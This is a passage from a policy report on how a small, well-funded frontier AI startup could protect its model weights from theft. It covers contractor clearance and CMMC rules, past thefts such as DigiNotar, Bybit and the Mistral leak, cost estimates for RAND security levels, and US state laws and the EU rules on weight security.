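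This check can expose an investor who is a front for a foreign state, which a startup would struggle to do from public records. But at a March meeting of NISPPAC (2026), a committee that advises on the clearance programme, an industry representative complained that one question, about any agreements with foreign persons, required months of internal work. SSI would have to include any agreements its Tel Aviv office has signed with local landlords and suppliers.

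DCSA aims to finish facility and ownership vetting within 14 days of receiving a company's package in 90% of cases, and within 30 days in the rest. These targets exclude the time a company needs to find a sponsor and prepare the package. *Getting a Facility Clearance* reports that the government publishes no average for the whole process, and quotes the agency as saying it can't give a timeline.

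Individual clearances take longer. According to official figures that ClearanceJobs reported, contractor staff wait an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. A Secret clearance takes 197 days.

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives much lower official figures of 60 days for the tier that includes Top Secret and 40 days for the tier that includes Secret. But these cover only the investigation, and only the fastest 90% of cases, so a lab planning its staffing should use the longer figures. The agency's queue is also growing, from 98,000 pending investigations in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the April-to-June quarter.

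About 80% of workers start sooner, after a preliminary decision based on partial checks, though the data are incomplete. Someone who already has a clearance can move within the department in about two days, so a startup with a facility clearance could staff a security team quickly by hiring cleared people. It probably couldn't do this with researchers, because few of the best AI researchers are likely to have clearances.

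ClearanceJobs reports that contractors account for about 984,000 enrolments in the government's continuous automated checks. Companies complain that the government sets no deadline for resolving alerts, and that an unresolved alert can stop an employee from moving to a new project.

Government inspectors are also supposed to visit cleared sites, but there are too few inspectors. The agency completed only about a third of its required security reviews in the 2023 fiscal year, according to k4i's *DOD Has Known About the DCSA Workforce Gap for Years*, a blog summary of a GAO report. A facility clearance therefore doesn't guarantee that the government has recently checked the company's defences.

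### Weaker rules for unclassified data

Much of what contractors hold is sensitive but not classified, such as technical drawings. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the department's programme for checking that contractors protect this information. It has three levels:

| Level | Information | Security requirements | Who was to check | Position since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
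| 1 | Ordinary contract information | 15 | The company, every year | In force |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The company or, for defence-related information, an outside assessor, every three years | Self-assessment, with some government checks |
| 3 | Critical controlled information | 134 | Government assessors, every three years | Not yet introduced |

On 13 July 2026, the department suspended the next phase, which would have made outside assessments a condition of many contracts from November. Existing security requirements still apply, according to DoD CIO, the department's information office. DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2* reports that more than 100,000 companies needed an outside assessment but only about 100 assessors could provide one. The department also feared that the cost would drive small firms away. By late October,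 its task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

Few small contractors have a certificate. The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits the assessors, counted about 2,000 contractors of all sizes with Level 2 certificates in August. The SBA (2026), the government's small-business agency, says CMMC affects more than 100,000 small businesses. Even if every certified contractor were small, they would make up at most 2% of those businesses. Some of the others may meet the requirements without a certificate, but nobody outside those companies has confirmed it.

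The Cyber AB calls self-assessment a failed method. It has an interest in saying so, but a 2019 inspector general's report also found that contractors did not consistently implement the rules. More persuasively, the Cyber AB found its own self-assessments less rigorous than the outside assessment that followed, because technical staff who report a gap to their bosses may seem to be admitting poor work. A startup with three security engineers would have the same problem.

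Small firms can meet the Level 2 requirements. About 80% of the assessors are small businesses, and they had to pass an assessment against the same 110 requirements. The Cyber AB passed with a very small technical team by hiring an outside company to manage and monitor its systems and keeping sensitive data in an enclave in Microsoft's government cloud.

A company that passes Level 2 is still far from being able to stop a state. Level 2 requires measures such as multi-factor login, limited access rights, logging and software updates, but it lets a company keep its network connected to the internet. Level 3 adds 24 requirements to address the skilled, persistent groups that often work for states, but it hasn't started yet.

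The programme also wouldn't cover most of what a frontier startup needs to protect. GAO explains that controlled unclassified information must come from the government or from work on its behalf. Weights that a startup trained for itself with private money don't qualify.

### What the government supplies

The government investigates contractors' staff, accredits their secure buildings and gives them information about attackers. The National Security Agency (NSA) offers them free intelligence about threats to the defence industry and looks for weaknesses in their networks. Contractors must also report certain intrusions, which helps the government connect attacks on different companies. A startup on its own can't make these connections because it sees only what happens on its own network.

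Few contractors use the NSA's help. GAO put the number at about 1,600 in August 2025, less than 1% of the department's suppliers. The help is probably the best-value protection available to a small firm, since an intelligence agency may recognise an intruder that the firm's own staff would miss.

The government can also bring more serious charges against people who steal classified information. Joshua Schulte, who leaked the CIA's hacking tools, received a 40-year sentence in 2024, most of it for espionage and related crimes. Linwei Ding received less than a year for stealing Google's trade secrets. The cases differ in many ways, but an employee who steals a startup's unclassified weights would face charges more like Ding's. Neither sentence would deter a hacker who works for a foreign state and stays there.

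### The thefts

The table covers eight losses from contractors, intelligence agencies and private companies. For each one, the last column lists a control that would probably have stopped the thief's method, although a determined state might then have tried another.

| Victim and date of theft | Size | Way in | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian aerospace subcontractor, 2016 | About 50 staff | Help-desk software with a year-old flaw | Prompt updates |
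| US Navy contractor, 2018 | Not public | Not public | Keeping the data on a classified network |
| Trenchant, a unit of L3Harris, 2022–2025 | Parent company has tens of thousands of staff | Its own general manager | Two-person control over copying |
| CIA hacking unit, 2016 | Agency with thousands of staff | A software developer | Limits on administrator rights and portable drives |
| NSA hacking tools, 2013–2016 | Agency with tens of thousands of staff | Not public | Unknown |
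| DigiNotar, 2011 | Small firm, sold that year for about €10 million | Outdated software on public web servers | Isolating the machines that sign certificates |
| Bybit, 2025 | More than 60 million users | A laptop at its supplier, Safe | Checking each transfer on an independent device |
| Mistral, 2024 | About two dozen staff | An employee of a customer | Giving customers access to the model but not the file |

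The Australian subcontractor is the closest in size to a small lab. In July 2016, an intruder entered its network and later took about 30 gigabytes of data on the F-35 fighter, the P-8 patrol aircraft, a guided bomb kit and several naval ships. The company had one IT employee, who had been in the job for nine months. Some of its internet-facing services still accepted "admin" as both username and password, and all its servers shared one administrator password.

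The company didn't discover the theft. Australia's signals intelligence agency learned of it from a partner organisation that November, and an agency official described it at a conference in October 2017. The government said the data was commercially sensitive but not classified, and that it didn't know whether the intruder worked for a state. The theft is therefore better evidence of how little skill an attacker needed than of what a state can do.

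The firm was also four levels down the chain of contracts. The F-35's main manufacturer has more than 100,000 employees, but a thief could get some of the aircraft's data from a company with one person in IT. A lab that sends weights or research to a small partner takes the same risk, however good its own defences are.

The theft from the US Navy contractor was larger. The Washington Post reported in June 2018 that Chinese government hackers had taken 614 gigabytes in January and February. The files included plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile, submarine radio-room information and sensor data. The contractor kept them on its unclassified network, although officials considered them highly sensitive when combined. Officials didn't name the company, which worked for a Navy research centre in Rhode Island.

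In the Navy theft, a state stole 614 gigabytes from a contractor, more than the roughly half a terabyte that a compressed copy of Thinking Machines' Inkling takes up. If the contractor had capped outbound data at 1 gigabyte a day, the theft would have taken 614 days, giving the contractor far more time to notice.

Both companies lost unclassified data before CMMC existed, so these thefts aren't evidence of whether the programme works. But they are evidence of why the department wanted outside checks, because both companies already had a duty to protect the data, and the Australian firm had still missed basic precautions that an assessor would have spotted in a day.

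The most recent contractor theft got around much stronger defences. Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, which develops hacking tools for the United States and its allies. In October 2025, he pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight components of these tools over three years. He sold them to a Russian broker, whose customers include the Russian government, for a promised payment of millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Prosecutors estimated the company's loss at $35 million.

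According to court documents reported by TechCrunch, Williams had unrestricted access to the company's secure network and carried the tools out of its Sydney and Washington offices on a portable drive. When the company suspected a leak, Williams oversaw the internal investigation. No air gap, government clearance or limit on network traffic would have stopped him. His case is a strong argument for applying two-person control to company leaders too, and for having someone outside management investigate suspected leaks.

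### When intelligence agencies lost their own tools

The US intelligence agencies have all the protections of the contractor system and more, including polygraph tests, secure buildings and their own spies, but they still lost some of their most valuable secrets. In 2013, the contractor Edward Snowden copied a vast number of NSA documents and gave many to journalists. From August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published NSA hacking tools, some dating from 2013. Nobody has publicly established how the group got them.

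In 2017, North Korea used one of the tools in the WannaCry attack and Russia used it in NotPetya. Together the two attacks did billions of dollars of damage around the world. The NSA had also failed to notice that a contractor, Harold Martin, was taking data home. Over two decades he took about 50 terabytes, enough for 25 copies of a two-terabyte model. The authorities never publicly linked Martin to the Shadow Brokers.

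The CIA's loss is better documented. Schulte copied the agency's hacking tools in 2016, and WikiLeaks began publishing material about them in March 2017. An internal review estimated that the CIA had lost between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data. Staff shared administrator passwords, the agency had no effective controls on portable drives, and it didn't monitor what users did on the network. The reviewers concluded that the unit had prioritized building new tools over securing its own systems. An AI lab competing to train a better model could easily neglect security for the same reason.

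It may be possible to protect a valuable file despite these failures. The CIA had omitted controls that RAND expects from AI companies even at security levels well below SL5, and a small lab could install them in weeks. Both agencies also had to trust far more people than a startup does. But the losses suggest that government clearances wouldn't solve a lab's insider problem, because Snowden, Martin and Schulte all had them.

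### Private companies with one valuable secret

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites. Anyone who could use its signing keys could impersonate a website such as Gmail and read what users sent to it. Like a frontier startup, DigiNotar was small and held a secret worth far more to a government than the company was to investors.

An intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers in June 2011 and moved through the internal network to the machines that issued certificates. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, found that these machines all belonged to one Windows domain, so one administrator login gave access to all of them. The intruder issued at least 531 false certificates. Someone then used a false certificate for Google's websites to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran.

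An anonymous hacker claimed to have done the break-in alone. But intercepting traffic across Iran requires control of the country's networks, so the Iranian state probably either took part or obtained the certificates afterwards.

DigiNotar kept its signing keys in hardware designed to prevent copying. The intruder didn't need to copy them, because some keys were active and the hardware would sign certificates requested from the compromised machines. An intruder in a weight enclave could likewise use a model without copying its weights. Separating the signing machines completely from the office network would have been a better defence, and DigiNotar issued few enough certificates to tolerate the inconvenience.

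DigiNotar found the intrusion in July but did not disclose it. The public learned of it in late August, after an Iranian user reported a suspicious certificate. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt within a month.

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept most of its funds in wallets whose keys were offline and required several people to approve each transfer. On 21 February 2025, it lost about $1.5 billion in a single transfer that its staff had approved. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft.

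The attackers had started with Safe, the much smaller company whose Safe{Wallet} software Bybit used to prepare transfers. They infected a Safe developer's laptop and stole session tokens, temporary credentials that let them into Safe's Amazon cloud account without a fresh multi-factor login. They then added malicious code to Safe's website that tampered only with Bybit's transactions. Bybit's staff saw an ordinary transfer on their screens, but the data they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet. About two minutes after the theft, the attackers restored the website's original code.

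Safe's tokens were valid for up to 12 hours. A shorter limit, like the hourly logins that Anthropic requires for privileged cloud accounts, would have made the attack harder, though the attackers could have waited for the developer to log in again. The more important weakness was that all the approvers relied on the same website. If two custodians at a lab approve a transfer of weights on the same compromised screen, the second approval adds almost no protection. Each custodian should check the request on a separate device that shows exactly what the system will do.

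Bybit survived because within days it had borrowed enough to cover its customers' deposits. A lab whose weights were stolen couldn't recover that way, because a loan wouldn't make it the only holder of them again.

### An AI startup's leak without a spy

A model from Mistral, a French AI startup, leaked in January 2024, with no sign that a state was involved. An anonymous user posted the 70-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face under the name "miqu". A few days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and that an overenthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked it. Mistral was then less than a year old and valued at about €2 billion.

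The leaked files were compressed versions, and the largest was under 50 gigabytes, about a third of the model's original size. Users still found the model very capable, so the leak supports RAND's advice to assume that a thief needs much less than the full file. Mistral had watermarked the model, which helped identify it but couldn't stop anyone from downloading it.

The leak did little damage because Mistral had already made better models. Mensch jokingly suggested that the person who posted the file might credit the company. For a startup with a single unreleased model, the leak would have been a disaster. It was easy to avoid, because most customers can use a model on the developer's servers. A startup without customers has even less reason to let a copy leave its own servers.

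### The thefts nobody has counted

It would be a mistake to conclude from these cases that small firms usually lose. Like RAND's list of breaches, they leave out the attacks that failed and the thefts that never came to light. The number of publicly known thefts is roughly

known thefts = attempts × share that succeed × share of successes that become public

The number of publicly known thefts doesn't show how often small firms stop state attackers. Ten known thefts could result from 1,000 attempts, if 2% succeeded and half of those thefts became public, or from 200 attempts, if half succeeded and a tenth of those thefts became public. A small firm would have a 98% chance of stopping an attack in the first case and a 50% chance in the second.

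The thefts that became public also tend to be those that outsiders could see. Bybit's money left its account on a public ledger, Iranian users noticed DigiNotar's false certificates, and WikiLeaks and the Shadow Brokers published what they had. The CIA's reviewers admitted that if a foreign state had taken the agency's tools and kept quiet, the agency might still not have known. A state that stole model weights would also have strong reason to keep the theft secret.

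This also makes attackers look less skilled than they are. Old software flaws and default passwords are common in the known cases, partly because careless victims are easy to break into and partly because investigators can reconstruct a simple intrusion more easily than a sophisticated one. A startup should fix these weaknesses first, since attackers do use them. But it can't assume that a state will give up once they are fixed, or that the startup's staff would notice the next attempt. Even a watermark like Mistral's wouldn't expose the theft if the thief ran the model only on a closed government network.

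## Cost and time for a lab of sixty people

A well-funded AI lab can afford far more security than the Australian subcontractor, which had a single IT employee. This section uses a hypothetical lab to estimate how much protection that money can buy, and how soon. The lab has 60 staff, including three security engineers, and no public product. It has raised $2 billion and plans to spend it over three years, including $500 million a year on rented computing.

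### Why small firms pay more per person

Some security costs hardly depend on a company's size. Someone has to watch for intruders at three in the morning whether the company has 60 employees or 6,000. Other costs, such as laptops and background checks, grow with each person. For any company, then:

cost per employee = (fixed cost ÷ number of staff) + cost that grows with each person

RAND's benchmark for SL3 is a security team of at least 24 people or 5% of the staff, whichever is larger. Five per cent of sixty is three, so this lab needs 24, as does any other company with fewer than 480 employees. This makes the team a fixed cost for small companies. If the team, its tools, outside testing and guards cost $20 million a year, plus $15,000 for each employee, the lab would pay about $348,000 per employee, while a company of 480 would pay about $57,000.

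Costs like these can drive an ordinary small business out of a market, and the US Defense Department feared this when it suspended outside checks of its contractors. But this lab has raised $33 million per employee, and $348,000 is about 1% of that.

Money helps less with staffing. If the lab stayed at sixty people and 24 of them worked on security, only 36 would be left for research and everything else. If it hired 21 more security staff, it would have 81 employees, 30% of them in security. RAND expects SL4 to require a security team of about 100, which would bring the lab to about 157 employees, nearly two-thirds of them in security.

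Round-the-clock monitoring accounts for many of these people. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one monitoring post staffed takes just over four people working 40 hours each, or about five after allowing for holidays, illness and training. Two posts take about ten people, equal to a sixth of the lab's current staff.

The lab could pay an outside company to do the monitoring. RAND expects round-the-clock monitoring at SL2 and accepts an outside team for it. It also thinks small and mid-sized organisations are probably better off using large, trusted security platforms than building their own. But at SL3, any supplier whose staff could access sensitive material has to be about as secure as the lab itself. The lab also needs an employee who can shut down a machine when the supplier calls at night.

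New security staff could also steal the weights, and some will have very wide access. If each employee had a 0.5% chance of becoming a thief in a given year, growing from 60 to 157 people would raise the chance of having at least one thief from 26% to 54%. Most of the new staff should therefore have no access to the weights.

RAND's team sizes may be too high for this lab. They date from 2024, before AI models could do much of the log reading and network testing. A lab with one cluster and sixty laptops also has less to defend than OpenAI or Anthropic. But even if AI halved the numbers, SL4 would require about 50 security staff, almost as many people as the lab employs now.

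### A yearly budget

RAND gives no prices for its security levels. **Every figure in the table below is an assumption except the team sizes for SL3 and SL4, which come from RAND.** A monitoring analyst costs $200,000 to $400,000 a year (including shares and overheads), any other security specialist $400,000 to $800,000, and a guard $100,000 to $200,000. The lab staffs two monitoring seats at SL3 and four at the higher levels.

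| Yearly cost in millions of dollars | Assumed quantities for SL3, SL4 and SL5 | SL3 | SL4 | Attempt at SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security team | 24, 100 and 150 people (the first two from RAND) | 7.6–15.2 | 36–72 | 56–112 |
| Dedicated, isolated computing | An extra 1–3%, 5–15% and 20–50% on the computing bill | 5–15 | 25–75 | 100–250 |
| Tools and special hardware | Rough guesses | 3–6 | 10–25 | 30–80 |
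| Outside attack testing | Rough guesses | 2–5 | 5–15 | 10–30 |
| Vetting | Two checks a year for 40, 100 and 200 people, at $5,000–10,000 each | 0.4–0.8 | 1–2 | 2–4 |
| Secure rooms, spread over three years | None, 5,000 and 30,000 square feet, at $600–1,500 per square foot | 0 | 1–2.5 | 6–15 |
| Guards | 5, 15 and 80 people | 0.5–1 | 1.5–3 | 8–16 |
| **Total** | | **19–43** | **80–195** | **212–507** |
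| **Share of $2 billion over three years** | | **3–6%** | **12–29%** | **32–76%** |

On these assumptions, the lab can easily afford SL3. It can also afford SL4, but it would have to train smaller models or raise more money. Attempting SL5 would take close to a third of its funding, or more. The last column gives only the cost of an attempt, because RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

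The only published figure to compare with this comes from *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a February 2024 talk by Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and now runs the nonprofit Palisade Research. Ladish put the cost of SL5 at roughly a third of an AI company's total budget, but said the estimate was not well calibrated. His figure matches the bottom of the SL5 range, but both are guesses, so the match doesn't confirm either one.

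Computing and staff make up most of the total cost. At SL3, RAND wants the weights kept on machines that no other organisation shares. At SL4, the lab's hardware needs at least a separate room, and RAND suspects that the large cloud providers' standard services can't meet its isolation rules, though a more specialised service might. The lab would have to negotiate these arrangements, and the extra charge would depend on its computing bill rather than its head count. The lab spends over $8 million per employee on computing, so a 1% surcharge would add more than $80,000 per employee.

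Secure rooms are cheap by comparison. Building 30,000 square feet to SCIF rules would cost $18 million to $45 million, less than the lab spends on computing in five weeks. Vetting would cost even less, although RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for extensively screening everyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems every six months. Doubling either estimate would barely change the totals.

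Bodyguards could cost more than the table allows for. At SL5, RAND calls for physical protection for senior officials and everyone with access to sensitive material. Keeping one guard beside a person day and night takes about five guards, so protecting ten people this way would take about 50 guards, and protecting all sixty would take about 300, five times the lab's present staff. Most staff would probably need only lighter protection, such as a secure home and a number to call in an emergency.

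Outside attack testing is probably good value. RAND's SL3 benchmark describes an elite team with substantial funding and access to the lab's code and an employee's login. More than 20 leaders and experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked writing specifications for this kind of top-tier testing as the second most cost-effective use of effort. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests and could profit from the recommendation. The case for testing at a small lab doesn't depend on the ranking, though, because a single test can cover most of the lab's systems.

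### What money can't buy quickly

Few people have the experience that the higher levels require. At SL3, at least one member of the security team should have hands-on experience defending against attackers with state-level capabilities, or working as one. At SL4, RAND recommends at least ten such people, along with top experts who can find important zero-days. The lab would compete for them with governments, security companies and much larger AI companies. High pay may attract some of them, but it doesn't increase the number of qualified people within a year.

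According to Ladish, Anthropic had two part-time security people in 2022 and a few dozen in early 2024, with plans to double the team soon. A better-known company therefore took about two years to build a security team of the size that RAND expects at SL3.

If the invented lab hired one qualified person a month, it would reach 24 after 21 months. Reaching 100 at that rate would take about eight years, and even at four hires a month it would take two years. Hiring faster also gives the lab less time to vet each person, which is dangerous when a state may be sending some of the applicants.

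Government clearances take months, and this lab couldn't apply for them without a sponsor. It could pay builders to work faster, but if designing and building the secure rooms takes 18 months, doubling the budget might save only a few months.

The lab has the least control over chips, whose security features take years to develop, according to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The lab is unlikely to get a chip redesigned for it by renting $500 million worth of computing a year.

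Money can't fully buy back the research speed lost to isolation either.

Despite these limits, the lab can improve its security a lot in the first year. RAND (2024) listed eight urgent measures and thought that companies could complete most of them within about a year if they prioritised them. The measures include keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access, starting an insider threat programme and hiring outsiders to test the defences by attacking them. The list also includes confidential computing, which RAND considered harder than the rest. A lab of sixty should be able to find every copy of the weights and remove unneeded permissions faster than a large company.

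A startup can finish that list without reaching SL3. In 2025, Thiergart, the SL5 Task Force's co-leader, estimated that most frontier labs had roughly finished SL2 and were working towards SL3. The reviews reported this December put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. A startup that promises its investors SL3 within twelve months is promising a level of security that much larger companies have worked towards for years.

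### How soon SL5 could be ready

The SL5 Task Force wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives the target as three to six months. The lab would build the rooms, buy the hardware and prepare the staff years ahead, while still working under looser rules. It would switch to strict rules once it decided that a model needed full protection.

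This suits a company that doesn't yet know whether its models will become targets, because it postpones most of the loss in research speed, though less of the cost. The invented lab would pay for rooms and equipment it might never use, and for far more security staff than it needed day to day. If it instead waited at SL3 with a team of 24, it would have to hire at least 76 more people in six months, about 13 a month, because SL5 includes everything in SL4.

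Activating SL5 also can't recover weights that a state stole while the lab was still deciding, so the strict rules would then protect only later models. The lab should therefore activate SL5 before a major training run begins, when it can only guess how capable the model will be.

In its 2024 report, RAND expected some of the critical measures against the most capable attackers to take significant time to develop and install, for example five years. Five years from the report is 2029, the later of the Task Force's two dates, but RAND didn't predict when anyone would finish. It also doubted that the work would happen at all unless someone actively pushed for it.

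### Nevo's national programme

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which Sella Nevo wrote for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes that the US government lead the effort. Nevo was also the first author of RAND's study. Under the proposal, the White House would coordinate the defence, commerce and energy departments, the intelligence agencies and others over two to three years to work on software, hardware, staff, buildings and services that all labs could use.

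The hypothetical lab can't buy much of what the programme proposes. Defence researchers would develop ways to rewrite insecure software without changing what it does. Agencies would share technology that protects chips from tampering and design a screening process for AI staff. The NSA, the CIA and the US military's Cyber Command would attack important AI systems every three months, using zero-days and break-ins that commercial testers can't match.

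After a feasibility study, the government would first pay for small pilot sites that can run models but not do their main training. These sites could also take in a model in an emergency, if its developer discovered only after training that it was critical to protect. The government would then build full-scale data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. It would own them and run them jointly with companies, as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories.

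A single such project could cost ten times what the invented lab has raised, so the lab could not build one alone. The emergency sites would suit it well, because it may not know in advance which of its models will matter. But the weights would stay in an ordinary cluster throughout the main training run, and a thief could copy a checkpoint during that time. In Nevo's plan, the full-scale sites come after successful pilots, so the lab can't count on one being ready for its first large model.

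Nevo wants the government to prepare these defences without necessarily requiring companies to use them yet. This avoids slowing AI research before anyone knows how much security it needs, but a lab could decline to use SL5 tools even when they are available.

### The weights may come first

Suppose the invented lab starts its first large training run in six months and finishes it three months later. It would have a complete set of frontier weights by September 2027, and useful checkpoints before that. At one hire a month, its security team would have 12 of its 24 members by then. The team would reach full size in September 2028, a year too late for the first model, and SL5 might not exist until 2029.

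Having no product won't necessarily give the lab more time. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* predicts that AI companies' internal models will become attractive targets as China narrows the American lead. These include models awaiting release and specialised models that help with AI research, and the invented lab might have both.

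The models that most need SL5 could also arrive before it does. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* notes that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, and that Anthropic's chief executive has said AI might be only one or two years from building its successor on its own. Company leaders have reasons to sound optimistic, but the Institute for Security and Technology also thinks automated AI research will probably come before SL5 without a change of course.

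The lab could delay the run until its defences are ready, but it spends about $56 million a month. A year's delay would use up $667 million, more than fifteen times the upper estimate of what a year at SL3 would cost. Some of that money would still pay for useful research on smaller models, but the investors would probably object.

Paying to save time makes more sense. Doubling the pay of the whole SL3 team would cost at most another $15 million a year, about what the lab spends in eight days. If the higher pay put the full team in place even a month earlier, it would cost much less than delaying the run by a month.

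RAND generally advises companies to get one security level working well before paying for the next. But it says a company that has to reach several levels within a few years should start the slowest parts of the higher levels in parallel. The invented lab is in that position, so it should choose a building with room for an enclave, begin recruiting specialists and negotiate for a private data hall now, while its small team deals with the urgent list.

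### Why founders and investors may underspend

At SL3, security probably saves the lab's owners more than it costs. Suppose investors value the lab at $10 billion and a theft would reduce that by $3 billion. A mid-range SL3 programme costs about $31 million a year. If it cuts the yearly chance of theft by ten percentage points, it saves the owners an expected $300 million a year.

However, an undiscovered theft may not lower the lab's valuation at the next funding round. If only a quarter of thefts were ever discovered, and the founders counted only those, the programme would seem to be worth $75 million, which is still more than it costs.

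SL4 looks much less attractive. It would cost about $106 million a year more than SL3. If it reduced the chance of theft by another five percentage points, it would be worth $150 million counting every theft, but only about $38 million counting a quarter of them. If the lab also had to delay its model by three months, it would spend another $167 million during the delay. On these invented numbers, founders who care only about the company's value would buy SL3 but not SL4.

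Ladish, who did no calculation, similarly judged that companies' own incentives might get them to SL3, and some of them to SL4, but very probably not to SL5. Nevo adds that competition makes the problem worse, because a company that spends heavily on security falls behind if its rivals don't. Nevo also helped write *AI Security Priorities*, which argues for public investment in measures that companies can't justify commercially, so the two works aren't independent support for public funding.

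Investors may care even less than founders. A venture fund invests in many startups and expects some to fail. If one startup's weights are stolen, the fund can lose no more than it invested, and it may lose just as much if the startup trains its model too late. Investors can also see a model's test results much more easily than whether anyone reads the security logs, so a lab that spends $40 million on security may look the same to them as one that spends $4 million.

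Investors could find out whether the lab can protect its weights by making part of each investment depend on an outside security test. The founders would have a reason to agree if nearly all of the company's value were in one unreleased model, or if they had started the lab because they worried about dangerous AI.

SL4 would also reduce both groups' power. Under RAND's benchmark, the lab vets its investors thoroughly, and its security team can veto network, product and workplace decisions that could weaken security, even commercially important ones. A founder who has raised $2 billion can easily pay for a security team, but may find it much harder to let that team stop a training run.

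## What governments require of small labs and offer them

A law can make founders pay for security even when the benefit to them alone doesn't justify the cost. Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI law that covers the protection of model weights. In all three laws, the provisions on weights apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a lab that has raised billions of dollars from investors but has no revenue is exempt from them.

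### The state laws and the EU's code

California's SB 53, included in AGORA's public archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

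A well-funded startup can easily exceed the first threshold. If an accelerator performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour (both rough assumptions), 10²⁶ operations take about 28 million accelerator-hours and cost about $83 million. The hypothetical lab of sixty people spends that much on computing in two months. Because it has no revenue, it would be a frontier developer but not a large frontier developer.

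Large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework and follow it. One of its ten topics is how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't set a security level, so a company could probably comply by describing modest protections and keeping to them.

California places lighter duties on smaller frontier developers, and none requires them to protect their weights. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A startup therefore wouldn't have to report that a foreign intelligence service had stolen its weights if the theft caused no such harm.

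They must also publish a short transparency report when they deploy a model. The report covers things like release date, languages and intended uses, but not security. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so a pure research lab might never have to publish one.

The revenue test also applies with a delay, so a startup that earned $600 million from its first product in 2027 would not have to publish a framework until 2028. A takeover could bring the duty forward, because the threshold counts the revenue of any company that controls the startup, but not that of investors without control.

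New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and uses the same two thresholds, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It exempts academic institutions and covers only models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Frontier developers have some reporting duties regardless of their revenue. Companies that only build on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

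Illinois's SB 315 requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor could check whether a company does what it says about its weights, which is more than California requires. Small labs don't need an auditor, although outsiders know least about their security.

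The European Union's AI Act decides which models need extra safeguards by computing power instead of revenue, so having no revenue doesn't exempt a startup. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it requires adequate cybersecurity for such models. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply, with simpler procedures for small companies. Signatories state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. These duties generally apply to models on the EU market, so an American lab without customers can avoid them.

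| Rule | Who has to address weight security | What it requires | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | A published account of how they protect unreleased weights, which they must follow | Frontier startups with less revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Much the same | The same startups, academic institutions and models with no link to New York |
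| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Much the same from 2028, plus yearly outside audits | Frontier startups with less revenue |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Adequate cybersecurity; signatories also name the attackers they aim to stop | Labs with no model on the EU market |

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the Illinois framework must cover unreleased weights, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the 2028 date. None of the four rules requires a company to be able to stop a state attacker.

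### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Microsoft and Amazon were at the lunch where the companies agreed to it, but didn't sign. No small lab signed either. Google and Nvidia supply SSI with computing, but their promises concern their own models.

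The six AI companies that signed the safety accord promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by independent board members. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes controls on what models can do, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but doesn't mention weight theft. A small lab that copied the accord would also have to ask its auditor to examine weight security.

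In December, the six agreed to form their teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord has no penalties but leaves open the possibility of making its steps law. A law based on the accord might then apply to startups that had no part in writing it.

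### What help a startup can ask for

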